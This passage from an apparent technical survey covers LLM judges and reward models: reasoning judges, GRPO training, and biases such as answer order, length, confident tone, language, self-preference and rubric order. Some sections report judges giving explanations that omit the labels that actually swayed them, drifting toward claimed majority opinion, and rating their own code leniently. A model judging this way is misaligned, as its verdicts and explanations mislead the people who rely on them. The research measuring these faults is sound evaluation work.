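| None | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Combining several verdicts | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven labeled examples | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Built-in reasoning | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points at all three model sizes. It took less than twice the compute for the two larger models and 2.2 times as much for the smallest. It also raised the average score in other languages from 75.6 to 84.5.

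Nearly all of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain came from hard chat questions and reasoning questions, where accuracy rose by 19 points on each. It rose by only 1 point on easy chat and 3.5 on safety. On safety, a rubric led to higher accuracy than reasoning did (95.3% against 87.7%), probably because a judge can't work out the rules of a safety policy by reasoning alone. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with reasoning.

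Larger judges have less to gain from reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning, and found that the room for improvement shrank as the models grew. Reasoning can still help a strong model on a hard judgment, as it did when Fable 5 compared research proposals. To save compute, the judge in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) first gives five quick verdicts and reasons at length only if they differ too much.

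### Prompting a judge to reason and training it to

A reasoning judge can be an ordinary model prompted to explain itself, a general reasoning model not trained to judge, or a model trained specifically to judge by reasoning. The evidence is weakest for prompting. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) asked two small models to reason before choosing. On RewardBench, Llama-3-8B fell from 68.8% to 58.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B barely moved, from 77.4% to 77.5%. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that small judges did worse with a short reasoning prompt, which narrowed the spread of their scores.

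Training the models to reason about human preferences changed this, bringing the same Llama model to 84.1% and the Qwen model to 85.3%. But some of the gain came from the preference data, not the reasoning. When Huang and colleagues used the same data to train ordinary reward models, which don't reason, the Llama version reached 83.9% and the Qwen version 77.3%. Reasoning therefore added only 0.2 points for Llama but 8 points for Qwen.

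The reasoning judge had a clearer advantage when the training data was poor. On the lowest-quality preference data, it stayed fairly stable, while the ordinary reward model did worse than guessing. The type of question matters too. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that most reward models without written output scored only about 70% on mathematical reasoning, and that models that write their judgments did better.

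General reasoning models have a mixed record as judges. Whitehouse and colleagues tested a version of Llama 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. It was more accurate than the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B on pairs with checkable answers (71.1% versus 65.7%) but less accurate on JudgeBench (46.0% versus 48.6%), where they counted a pair as correct only if the judge was right with the two responses in either order. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 68.9% on JudgeBench, higher than any judge they trained.

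### How developers train a reasoning judge

Training starts with pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 such pairs without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For 17,000 ordinary user requests, they had a model alter the request and answer the altered version, so the worse answer in each pair was fluent but addressed the wrong question. An altered bicarbonate question, for example, might ask how much would correct the whole deficit. The correct answer to that question, 780 mEq, would be dangerous as an answer to the original.

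During training, the judge reads the same pair of answers several times, each time writing its reasoning and picking an answer. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the mean reward for that pair and dividing by the standard deviation. If three of four attempts correctly pick Answer A, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +0.6 and the wrong one gets about −1.7. Training then makes the reasoning that led to A more likely and the reasoning that led to B less likely.

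This method makes a non-verifiable task verifiable, because a program can easily check whether the judge chose the answer labeled as better. The label may be wrong, however, since an answer to an altered request could also suit the original.

The reward also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. A judge that picks A because 780 mEq is dangerous gets the same reward as one that picks A because A is shorter. Over many varied pairs, bad reasons should lead to more wrong verdicts and so become rarer, but a bad reason that usually leads to the right verdict can persist.

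Before reinforcement learning, many developers train the judge to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. Huang and colleagues used only 707 examples from DeepSeek-R1. They deleted R1's long reasoning and kept the short explanation at the end, since one key fact often settles a comparison. After reinforcement learning, their Llama judge scored 84.1% with the shortened examples and 78.7% with the full ones.

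Longer reasoning can help other judges, however. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy improved as the limit rose. The judge started from a model that already reasoned at length, which may explain the difference.

### Four ways to build on the basic method

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained their judge, J1, to resist position bias. They gave it every pair in both orders during training, and in one version they rewarded it only if it was right both times. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this stricter reward cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on pairs with checkable answers, but only from 27.7% to 26.0% on JudgeBench.

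Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1 on the same pairs. It scores each answer separately and earns a reward when the better one scores higher. At 8 billion parameters it was right on 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs, while the pairwise version with the stricter reward was right in both orders on 45.4%. At 70 billion, both formats reached 60.0%. Reasoning therefore doesn't settle the choice between pairwise and pointwise judging, and a smaller model may again do better when it scores one answer at a time.

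RM-R1 first classifies a question as mainly chat or mainly reasoning. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, and for reasoning, it solves the problem before looking for errors in the answers. Chen and colleagues trained it on about 8,700 examples from stronger models and then with reinforcement learning.

As a control, they also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on all the data to give only the verdict. It scored 90.9% on RewardBench, compared with 91.4% for the reasoning judge. Averaged over three benchmarks, the gap was wider (77.4% compared with 81.2%), and most of it came from RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. RewardBench alone would have made reasoning look nearly useless, but *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that scores on RewardBench are close to the ceiling.

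In a published example of what the extra steps can do, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the examples from stronger models rates the longer, tidier list higher. RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight, and its reasoning criticizes that list for including "vision loss" as an untypical symptom. This objection looks careful but is doubtful, because damage to the retina is a known complication of the disease.

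DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek's judge, writes its own principles for each question and then scores the answers against them from 1 to 10. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy on hard chat barely changed when it wrote its own principles, going from 76.1% to 75.9%, but rose to 77.8% when they kept only principles that had led to correct scores. They therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM on writing and applying principles together, rewarding it for giving the best answer the highest score.

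DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times and add up the scores. Each attempt may use different principles, and 32 scores from 1 to 10 give a total between 32 and 320, so ties become rarer. Average accuracy across four sets of tests rose from 69.9% with one attempt to 71.0% with 32. It reached 72.8% when a second model discarded the half of the attempts that looked least reliable.

Repeating a judgment helps less when the attempts make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), five votes from a small Qwen model raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

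TIR-Judge can write and run Python code while it reasons. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a letter that must be in capitals and contain the letter O at least 40 times. An untrained Qwen judge counted 23 in the first letter and 20 in the second, then chose the second because it supposedly had more, although its own counts showed the opposite. TIR-Judge used code to count 58 and 60, so both letters met the minimum. It then chose the first because the second had some lowercase text.

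During training, TIR-Judge earns the full reward for a correct verdict only if its output has the right format and any code it writes runs without errors. For safety and general chat, it must also avoid using code. A correct verdict that fails any of these conditions earns a tenth of the reward. Xu and colleagues report gains over earlier reasoning judges of up to 6.4% in pointwise judging and 7.7% in pairwise judging.

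Giving a judge access to code without this training improved its results by less than 1% or made them worse. On one test of instruction-following, an untrained Qwen model's pointwise accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.1% when it had access to code. Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data without code. The judge with code did better on reasoning and precise instructions, but the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to compute.

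These are the pairwise scores of the four judges on RewardBench and on the part of another benchmark, PPE, that has checkable answers:

| Judge | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench (%) | PPE, checkable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 70 | 93.3 | 72.9 |
| RM-R1 | 32 | 90.9 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one attempt | 27 | 86.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 attempts, filtered | 27 | 90.4 | 63.2 |
| TIR-Judge | 8 | 89.1 | 75.7 |

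The table can't show which training method is best, because the judges were trained from different models. But TIR-Judge matched RM-R1 on checkable answers with a quarter of the parameters, so running code is probably a more efficient way to check facts than writing more text.

### The strongest judges of 2026

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge with 26 billion parameters that reasons about two answers, scores both and ranks them. It reached 88.3% on JudgeBench, one of the highest scores for a specialized judge in 2026, compared with 78.4% for RM-R1 in Xu and colleagues' tests. Its score fell to 83.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. Its developers built it partly for Indian languages but have not checked it against the preferences of people who speak them.

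A general-purpose model may judge even better. Norman and colleagues' best judge had a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench with any built-in reasoning switched off, which means about 94% accuracy if each answer is the better one half the time. The two tests may have treated ties and answer order differently, so the scores don't firmly rank the two models, but they suggest that a strong model without extended reasoning can match a smaller one trained to reason.

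### How reasoning changes a judge's biases

Reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to answer order, padding and claims about what other people prefer. It doesn't remove any of these biases, and it can also bias the judge toward text that imitates reasoning.

The best evidence for the improvement comes from Jayarao and colleagues, who edited prompts for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how often its verdict stayed the same:

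| Edit | Same verdict, reasoning off (%) | Same verdict, reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Lengthening the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Naming a demographic identity for one assistant | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Naming the source of an answer | 91.2 | 93.2 |

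The only exceptions within single categories were small and on chat questions. With reasoning on, naming the source changed slightly more verdicts on both easy and hard chat, and naming a demographic identity changed very slightly more on easy chat. Some of the overall improvement may be due to less random variation, because the researchers used a slightly lower sampling temperature with reasoning on and didn't subtract the verdict changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. Since they lengthened only the worse answer, a judge that dislikes long answers would look robust.

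Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with close relatives that don't reason. They told the judges that most people preferred the wrong answer. Averaged over four sets of preference data, accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy before the claim (%) | Accuracy after the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 39 |
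| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 70 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 37 |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 68 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 66 |

Under this pressure, both reasoning models lost a lot of accuracy, but less than related models did. GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, lost the least, so other differences between models can matter more than reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

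They also report that reasoning models prefer the later answer. DeepSeek-R1 was right 81% of the time when the better answer came second and 70% when it came first. But for DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 89% and 55%, so reasoning seems to have reduced a preference that DeepSeek's models already had. Even well-trained reasoning judges keep some position bias. The 70-billion-parameter J1 changed about 21% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

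On multiple-choice questions of fact, the results for false citations were mixed. A citation supporting a wrong option cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 11 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 22. But the Llama trained on R1's reasoning lost 20 points, while the original Llama lost 14. Learning to write in the style of a reasoning model evidently doesn't make a model as resistant to false citations as the reasoning model is.

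Wang and colleagues showed the new weakness by inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers, which made reasoning models more likely to choose the later one. In these models' own reasoning, such phrases often come just before a correction, which may be why the models treat the text that follows as more reliable. Asking a judge to review its own reasoning reduced the biases the researchers measured by up to 10% on preference data and 16% on factual questions.

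LLM judges can also overrate what reasoning models write. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of LLM judges preferred a reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while only 58% of human votes favored it. Surface style explained part of the judges' preference. More reasoning by the judge may not correct this preference, though the result doesn't show that reasoning judges are worse than other judges.

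### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A judge's explanation is useful for finding mistakes only if it mentions what decided the verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this by adding false labels to pairs of answers. When the first answer was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When they swapped the labels, it chose the first answer only 42% of the time. Labeling an answer as an expert's also made GPT-4o choose it more often.

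None of the explanations mentioned a label. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave reasons such as clarity or completeness. But the prompt required the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the choice. The experiment shows that explanations given after a verdict can be misleading, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning that comes before one.

A judge that reasons before it decides may still not disclose what influenced its decision. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models often followed a hint about the answer but rarely mentioned it. A judge can also mention an influence and still give in to it. In the reasoning that Wang and colleagues read, DeepSeek-R1 began with its own assessment, noticed a claim about majority opinion and then gradually changed its standards to agree.

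A judge's written argument is still worth reading because a person can check its facts and arithmetic. If a judge claims that 780 mEq is safe over four hours, a doctor can reject the claim without knowing why the judge made it. But finding out whether the label or the tone caused the verdict requires changing it and running the judge again.

### When the judge reads the answer's reasoning

A judge can also read the reasoning that led to an answer. Answer B includes its working, which makes the error easier to find but the answer more persuasive. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer factual questions, and it got 23% right. Ten judges then assessed the answers with and without Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

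The reasoning misled weak judges such as Qwen3-8B, which passed 58% of the answers without it and 88% with it. Stronger judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more selective. Sonnet passed 43% without the reasoning and 19% with it, and its agreement with the correct labels rose from 76% to 84%. But on questions that required combining several facts, its agreement fell from 85% to 78% because it rejected many more correct answers.

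The problem also affected a judge that could reason. GLM-4-Z1-32B, a reasoning model, judged answers to the simpler factual questions much better than the ordinary GLM-4-32B when both saw only the answers. When the reasoning was included, the share of all answers that were wrong but passed rose from 15% to 44% for the reasoning model and from 47% to 64% for the ordinary one.

Tu and colleagues then inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made it less fluent without making it false. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. False facts had a stronger effect, so judges responded to both accuracy and fluency. Reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, made every judge more likely to accept wrong answers. It therefore makes sense to hide the reasoning from a weak judge on factual questions. A strong judge may gain from seeing it if the model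 that wrote it isn't too persuasive.

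## Which formats are most easily swayed by irrelevant features

In Tu and colleagues' study, true but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges reject more answers. A judge's format partly determines how easily such features sway it, and the best-documented difference is between judges that compare two answers and judges that score each answer alone.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

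Tripathi and colleagues had LLM judges evaluate the same edited answers by pairwise comparison and by pointwise scoring. They used two small open models (Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B) and two large ones (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B). Each edit added one of three distractors: an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, or excessive politeness and agreement. For comparisons, they combined the judge's probabilities for "A", "B" and "tie" over both orders of the answers. For pointwise scoring, they used the probability-weighted mean on a scale from 1 to 7. They read these probabilities directly instead of sampling replies, so chance explains little of any change in the verdicts.

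Their first test used open-ended questions from MT-Bench. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini add a distractor to the losing answer, and then asked the judge again. They counted the verdict as flipped if the judge now preferred the edited answer. They told o3-mini not to change any facts or numbers, even to correct a mistake. On the bicarbonate question, a judge that had chosen Answer A would then see a version of Answer B that sounded even more authoritative but still recommended 780 mEq.

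The second test used 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Each prompt contains a question and three formatting rules. One prompt asks for a summary of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with bullet points in one of them and the keywords "calculate", "file" and "conclusion". The judge had to consider only the formatting. Both answers in each pair followed all the rules, so the right verdict was a tie.

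| Judge | Flipped verdicts, pointwise (%) | Flipped verdicts, pairwise (%) | Equal answers tied, pointwise (%) | Equal answers tied, pairwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 32.8 | 84.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 37.8 | 93.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.2 | 38.0 | 86.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.9 | 32.3 | 88.0 | 7.3 |

On average, a distractor flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of pointwise ones. The three distractors were about equally effective, and the larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. In the second test, the pairwise judges almost never called a tie, although the prompt allowed ties and a tie was the correct verdict for every pair.

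Some of the flips on MT-Bench may have been correct. Many of the original answers came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B, and a reader might prefer o3-mini's more expert wording. Both formats were tested on the same edits, so real improvements can't explain the gap by themselves. But a pointwise judge whose scores didn't reflect a real improvement would look robust in this test.

### Whether pointwise scoring is just less sensitive

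A judge that gave every answer a 7 would call every pair a tie and never flip, but it would be useless. This is a serious concern for pointwise scoring because its scores do bunch together. The tie rates in the table may also make pointwise scoring look better than it is. Probability-weighted averages are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded them or used the most likely score, and either choice hides small shifts.

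Tripathi and colleagues' best reply is a test with answers of unequal quality. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three formatting rules and others that broke one, two or three of them. The two large judges then had to identify the better answer. Without distractors, they usually succeeded in both formats, especially when the worse answer broke several rules. Giving the worse answer an assertive tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy when that answer broke one or two rules, but hardly changed pointwise accuracy. A judge that ignored differences in quality would have failed even without the assertive tone, so these pointwise judges were responding to the rules and largely ignoring the tone.

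This answers the objection only for clear mistakes. A broken formatting rule is easy to see in a single answer, and the test covered only one distractor. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) describes a harder case, in which small judges assessed the reasoning behind correct answers and were measured against a standard set by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did little better than guessing when they scored each piece of reasoning alone, while comparison stayed more reliable across judges.

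Tripathi and colleagues' leaderboard experiment also shows that a stable ranking can be a poor one. They ranked the six models that had answered the MT-Bench questions, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Under pairwise judging by Llama 3.3 70B, those models climbed sharply, although their content had not improved. Under pointwise scoring, the ranks moved less, but the three lowest-ranked models included GPT-4, the strongest of the six. Unless that is an error in the paper, the pointwise ranking was worse to begin with.

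Pairwise judges have the opposite weakness of picking winners where there may be no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave pairs of answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale. They still chose winners when they compared the answers, and on many questions with almost equal scores, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

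When a judge has to choose between two answers that it scores equally, its choice isn't always arbitrary. GPT-5 could often pick the better answer in such pairs. Looking for a difference helps when the most visible one matters, such as a different dose, but does harm when it is irrelevant, such as a different tone.

### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested this by using two kinds of pairs. The ordinary pairs were 1,131 from MT-Bench. The misleading pairs were 319 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks good but departs from the instruction. They also tested a hybrid method called PREPAIR. These are the accuracies in percent:

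| Judge | Misleading: pointwise | Misleading: pairwise | Misleading: PREPAIR | Ordinary: pointwise | Ordinary: pairwise | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Pointwise scoring was more accurate on the misleading pairs with every judge, and comparison was more accurate on the ordinary pairs. Ties inflate comparison's lead on MT-Bench, where the researchers used whole-number scores, which often tie. On chat questions from RewardBench, they used the probability-weighted mean, which rarely ties, and comparison was still more accurate by about 4 to 12 points. Pointwise scoring is therefore safer when bad answers are likely to look good, and comparison is better when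 style and quality mostly go together.

Jeong and colleagues had a pairwise judge write down the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before deciding, then read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described a weakness of the worse answer but chose that answer anyway. Two of the researchers checked the explanations themselves, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result suggests that many mistakes come from how a judge weighs the answers against each other.

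In PREPAIR, the judge first analyzes each answer in its own call, without seeing the other. It then reads both answers and both analyses and picks a winner. In one case, a user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer lists many applications, and the other describes a robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers directly, it chose the list for its breadth. When it analyzed the list alone, it wrote that the user had asked for one example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

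Analyzing each answer in a separate call helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4o. In a control where GPT-3.5 wrote the same two analyses with both answers in view, its accuracy on misleading pairs was 37.6%, compared with 54.2% for PREPAIR. GPT-4o scored 86.2% both ways. PREPAIR needs three calls for a single pair, but a judge can reuse each analysis, so ten answers need only ten analyses however many comparisons follow. On ordinary pairs, where comparison already works well, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points with GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

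The judges in both studies date from 2024 or earlier and had no reasoning mode, so the gap may be different today. On misleading pairs, the advantage of pointwise scoring shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to 2 with GPT-4o, which suggests that more capable judges are misled less often. Short written reasoning didn't help, and lowered GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy on those pairs from 85.9% to 83.1%. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that on easy pairs, a judge's scores and comparisons generally agreed less when it had to answer without an explanation. Reasoning may therefore bring the two formats closer. Lukassen and colleagues found with emotional rewrites that current judges still react to style in comparisons.

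### The language of the answer

The language of an answer can also sway a judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a correct option in one language and an incorrect option in another. The paper measured the preference for English as a judge's accuracy when the correct option was in English minus its accuracy when the correct option was in the other language. A judge that was right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second would have a 20-point preference for English.

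Most judges preferred English options when the question was in English. That may be partly sensible, since someone who asks in English may not be able to read an answer in Yoruba. Questions in other languages are a better test, and on those the judges differed. Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for many languages, still almost always preferred the English option, while M-Prometheus-14B, a specialized multilingual judge, almost always preferred the non-English one.

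These results don't show that pairwise comparison is more easily swayed by an answer's language than pointwise scoring is. Zhou and colleagues tested only pairwise judges. They cite several earlier studies in which pointwise judges gave lower scores to answers in languages with less training data. Scoring an answer alone removes the comparison with an English answer, but the judge may still give it a lower score because the judge is less capable in that language.

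### Self-preference

A judge's own writing style is another irrelevant feature. Pombal and colleagues measured how much it matters in four formats, using the ratio that divides a judge's rate of wrongly favoring its own answers by its rate for unrelated models. On IFEval, nine open models judged answers in one of these ways:

- a separate call for each criterion
- one call for all the criteria
- one score for the share of criteria met, such as 2/3
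- a comparison of two answers

The judge saw the same criteria in every format, so differences in information can't explain the results.

Self-preference was much stronger in comparisons than in the other formats. It was about the same whether the judge checked criteria or gave a single score. The single score also came from the criteria, which makes this similarity less surprising. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an overall score without criteria would compare.

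A comparison may make self-preference worse because the contrast with another model's answer helps a judge recognize its own. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. Self-preference may also come partly from the ease of predicting familiar text, but that doesn't explain all of it, because the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48 among the answers that each judge found easiest to predict.

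### Self-preference with checkable criteria

Objective criteria don't remove self-preference. On IFEval, a program can settle every criterion, such as whether an answer contains a comma. When judges checked each criterion in a separate call, eleven of the twelve still had ratios above 1, although most were so close to 1 that chance could explain the difference. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, most ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 20.

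That figure looks alarming, but GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is high mainly because it made so few mistakes about other models' code:

| Judge | Wrongly passed own failures (%) | Wrongly passed unrelated models' failures (%) | Ratio | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38 | 2 | 20.2 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 17 | 1.8 | 95 |
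| Llama 4 Maverick | 78 | 58 | 1.3 | 79 |

Llama 4 Maverick has the lowest ratio of the three but is by far the worst judge, even of its own code. GPT-5 failed only 337 tests but wrongly marked 128 of them as passes, which would raise its measured pass rate by about 2 percentage points. GPT-5 would be a good choice for judging other models' code but a poor one for finding bugs in its own.

GPT-5's remaining bugs may also be subtler than other models' and so harder for any judge to find. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was between about 5 and 12, depending on the other model. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on fewer than 250 tests, but even a ratio of about 5 is a large bias.

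More reasoning didn't help on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio rose from 0.98 at its default setting to 1.63 at high effort, while its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. This increase doesn't prove that reasoning makes a judge more partial. Fewer mistakes about other models make the denominator smaller, so the ratio can rise even if the judge becomes fairer to its own answers in absolute terms.

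### Self-preference on medical answers

The criteria in HealthBench include matters of opinion, such as tone, that no program can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large judges as the standard. They also subtracted each judge's average leniency, so that a lenient judge would not look biased toward itself. After this correction, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by between 4 and 5. A gap of 4 points could change the order of the leading models.

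Self-preference accounts for only part of Gemma's 11 points, because two Llama judges and two smaller Qwen judges also overrated Gemma's answers, by 3 to 5 points. Gemma's answers seem to contain faults that many judges miss. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no self-preference, scoring its own answers almost exactly as the majority did.

Self-preference was also stronger in conversations about communication, emergency referrals and global health, and slightly stronger for criteria that subtract points for a fault. A developer could reduce the problem by rewriting "the answer is dangerously overconfident" as a specific positive requirement, such as "the answer states that rapid correction is risky".

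Using several judges helps only partly. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges from different families lowered the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. The judges tend to make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

### The order of the levels in a scale rubric

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, but the order in which a rubric lists the scores can still sway it. The judge picks one description from the list, much like answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of that list affects the score. Six open models scored answers, stories and summaries from 1 to 5, repeating each judgment with ten orders of the five descriptions. Every score appeared twice in every position, so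 an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

Most judges didn't, and they favored different positions. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger gpt-oss-120b chose each close to 20% of the time. On the bicarbonate question, a judge like Gemma would be more likely to give Answer B a 5 if the scores were listed from 1 to 5, and more likely to give it a 1 if they were listed from 5 to 1.

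The effect on rankings can be large. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt by their average score over the ten orders, and again by their score with the usual order from 1 to 5. The top answer changed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes probably come from ties, because averaging over ten orders can separate answers that get the same whole-number score in a single order. This would explain why the top answer changed on 21–38% of prompts even with gpt-oss-120b, which showed little position bias.

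Averaging over different orders is a simple remedy. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement, so the gain depends on changing the order. For judges with little bias, averaging sometimes made no clear difference.

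Other fixes were less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and more reasoning effort didn't reliably reduce the bias. Showing the judge a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Lengthening or shortening the scale didn't solve the problem either, since the bias was usually smallest with three or five levels and larger with two or nine. The two-level scale included a description of each score, so the two-level result may not apply to a checklist where the judge only marks whether an answer meets a criterion.

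When one prompt contains several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position in the list and found that its average score changed in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's highest and lowest averages was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and the largest was 0.8. These results and Pan and colleagues' accuracy results both support using a separate call for each criterion. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with separate calls than with a single call for the whole list.

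### Biases by design

The table below combines these results with the earlier evidence on rubrics, references and reasoning. "Untested" marks combinations that none of these studies isolated. Judges can use rubrics, references and reasoning with either pairwise comparison or pointwise scoring, so those columns show what adding each one changes.

| Bias | Pairwise comparison | Pointwise scoring | Adding a rubric | Adding a reference answer | Adding reasoning |
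|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | Present, but weaker in current judges | Impossible with one answer per call | Untested | Untested | Reduces it |
| Length | Strong in 2024 judges; current judges may penalize padding | Weaker in 2024 judges | Human-written criteria help on misleading pairs | Untested | Reduces it in one small judge |
| Confident or flattering tone | Strong in 2024 judges | Weaker in 2024 judges | Human-written criteria help on misleading pairs | Untested | Untested for judges trained to reason |
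| Language of the answer | Most judges favor English when the question is in English | Present | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Self-preference | Strongest here | Weaker when the judge sees the criteria; otherwise no direct comparison | Doesn't remove it | Human-written references reduce it | More effort doesn't reduce it on IFEval |
| Order of score levels or criteria | Untested | Occurs only if the prompt lists them | Creates it in most judges | Doesn't remove it | More effort doesn't reliably reduce it |

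## Whether rubric rewards train better models than overall scores

A judge can be hard to mislead and still be a poor source of reward. In GRPO, a policy learns only from the differences between its own answers to a prompt, and those answers are often more alike than the pairs in a judge benchmark. To find out whether rubrics help, researchers have to train one copy of a model on rubric rewards and another on overall scores, then compare them.

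Several teams have compared the two since 2025, and models trained with rubric rewards usually did better, though the results varied a lot. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, one team's rubric-trained model scored 12 points higher than its model trained on overall scores, while another team's scored 3 points lower.

### Rewards before rubrics

In the early 2020s, the standard source of reward was a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. This works for any kind of request, but Gunjal and colleagues object that it takes many comparisons and that reward models tend to learn superficial features such as length.

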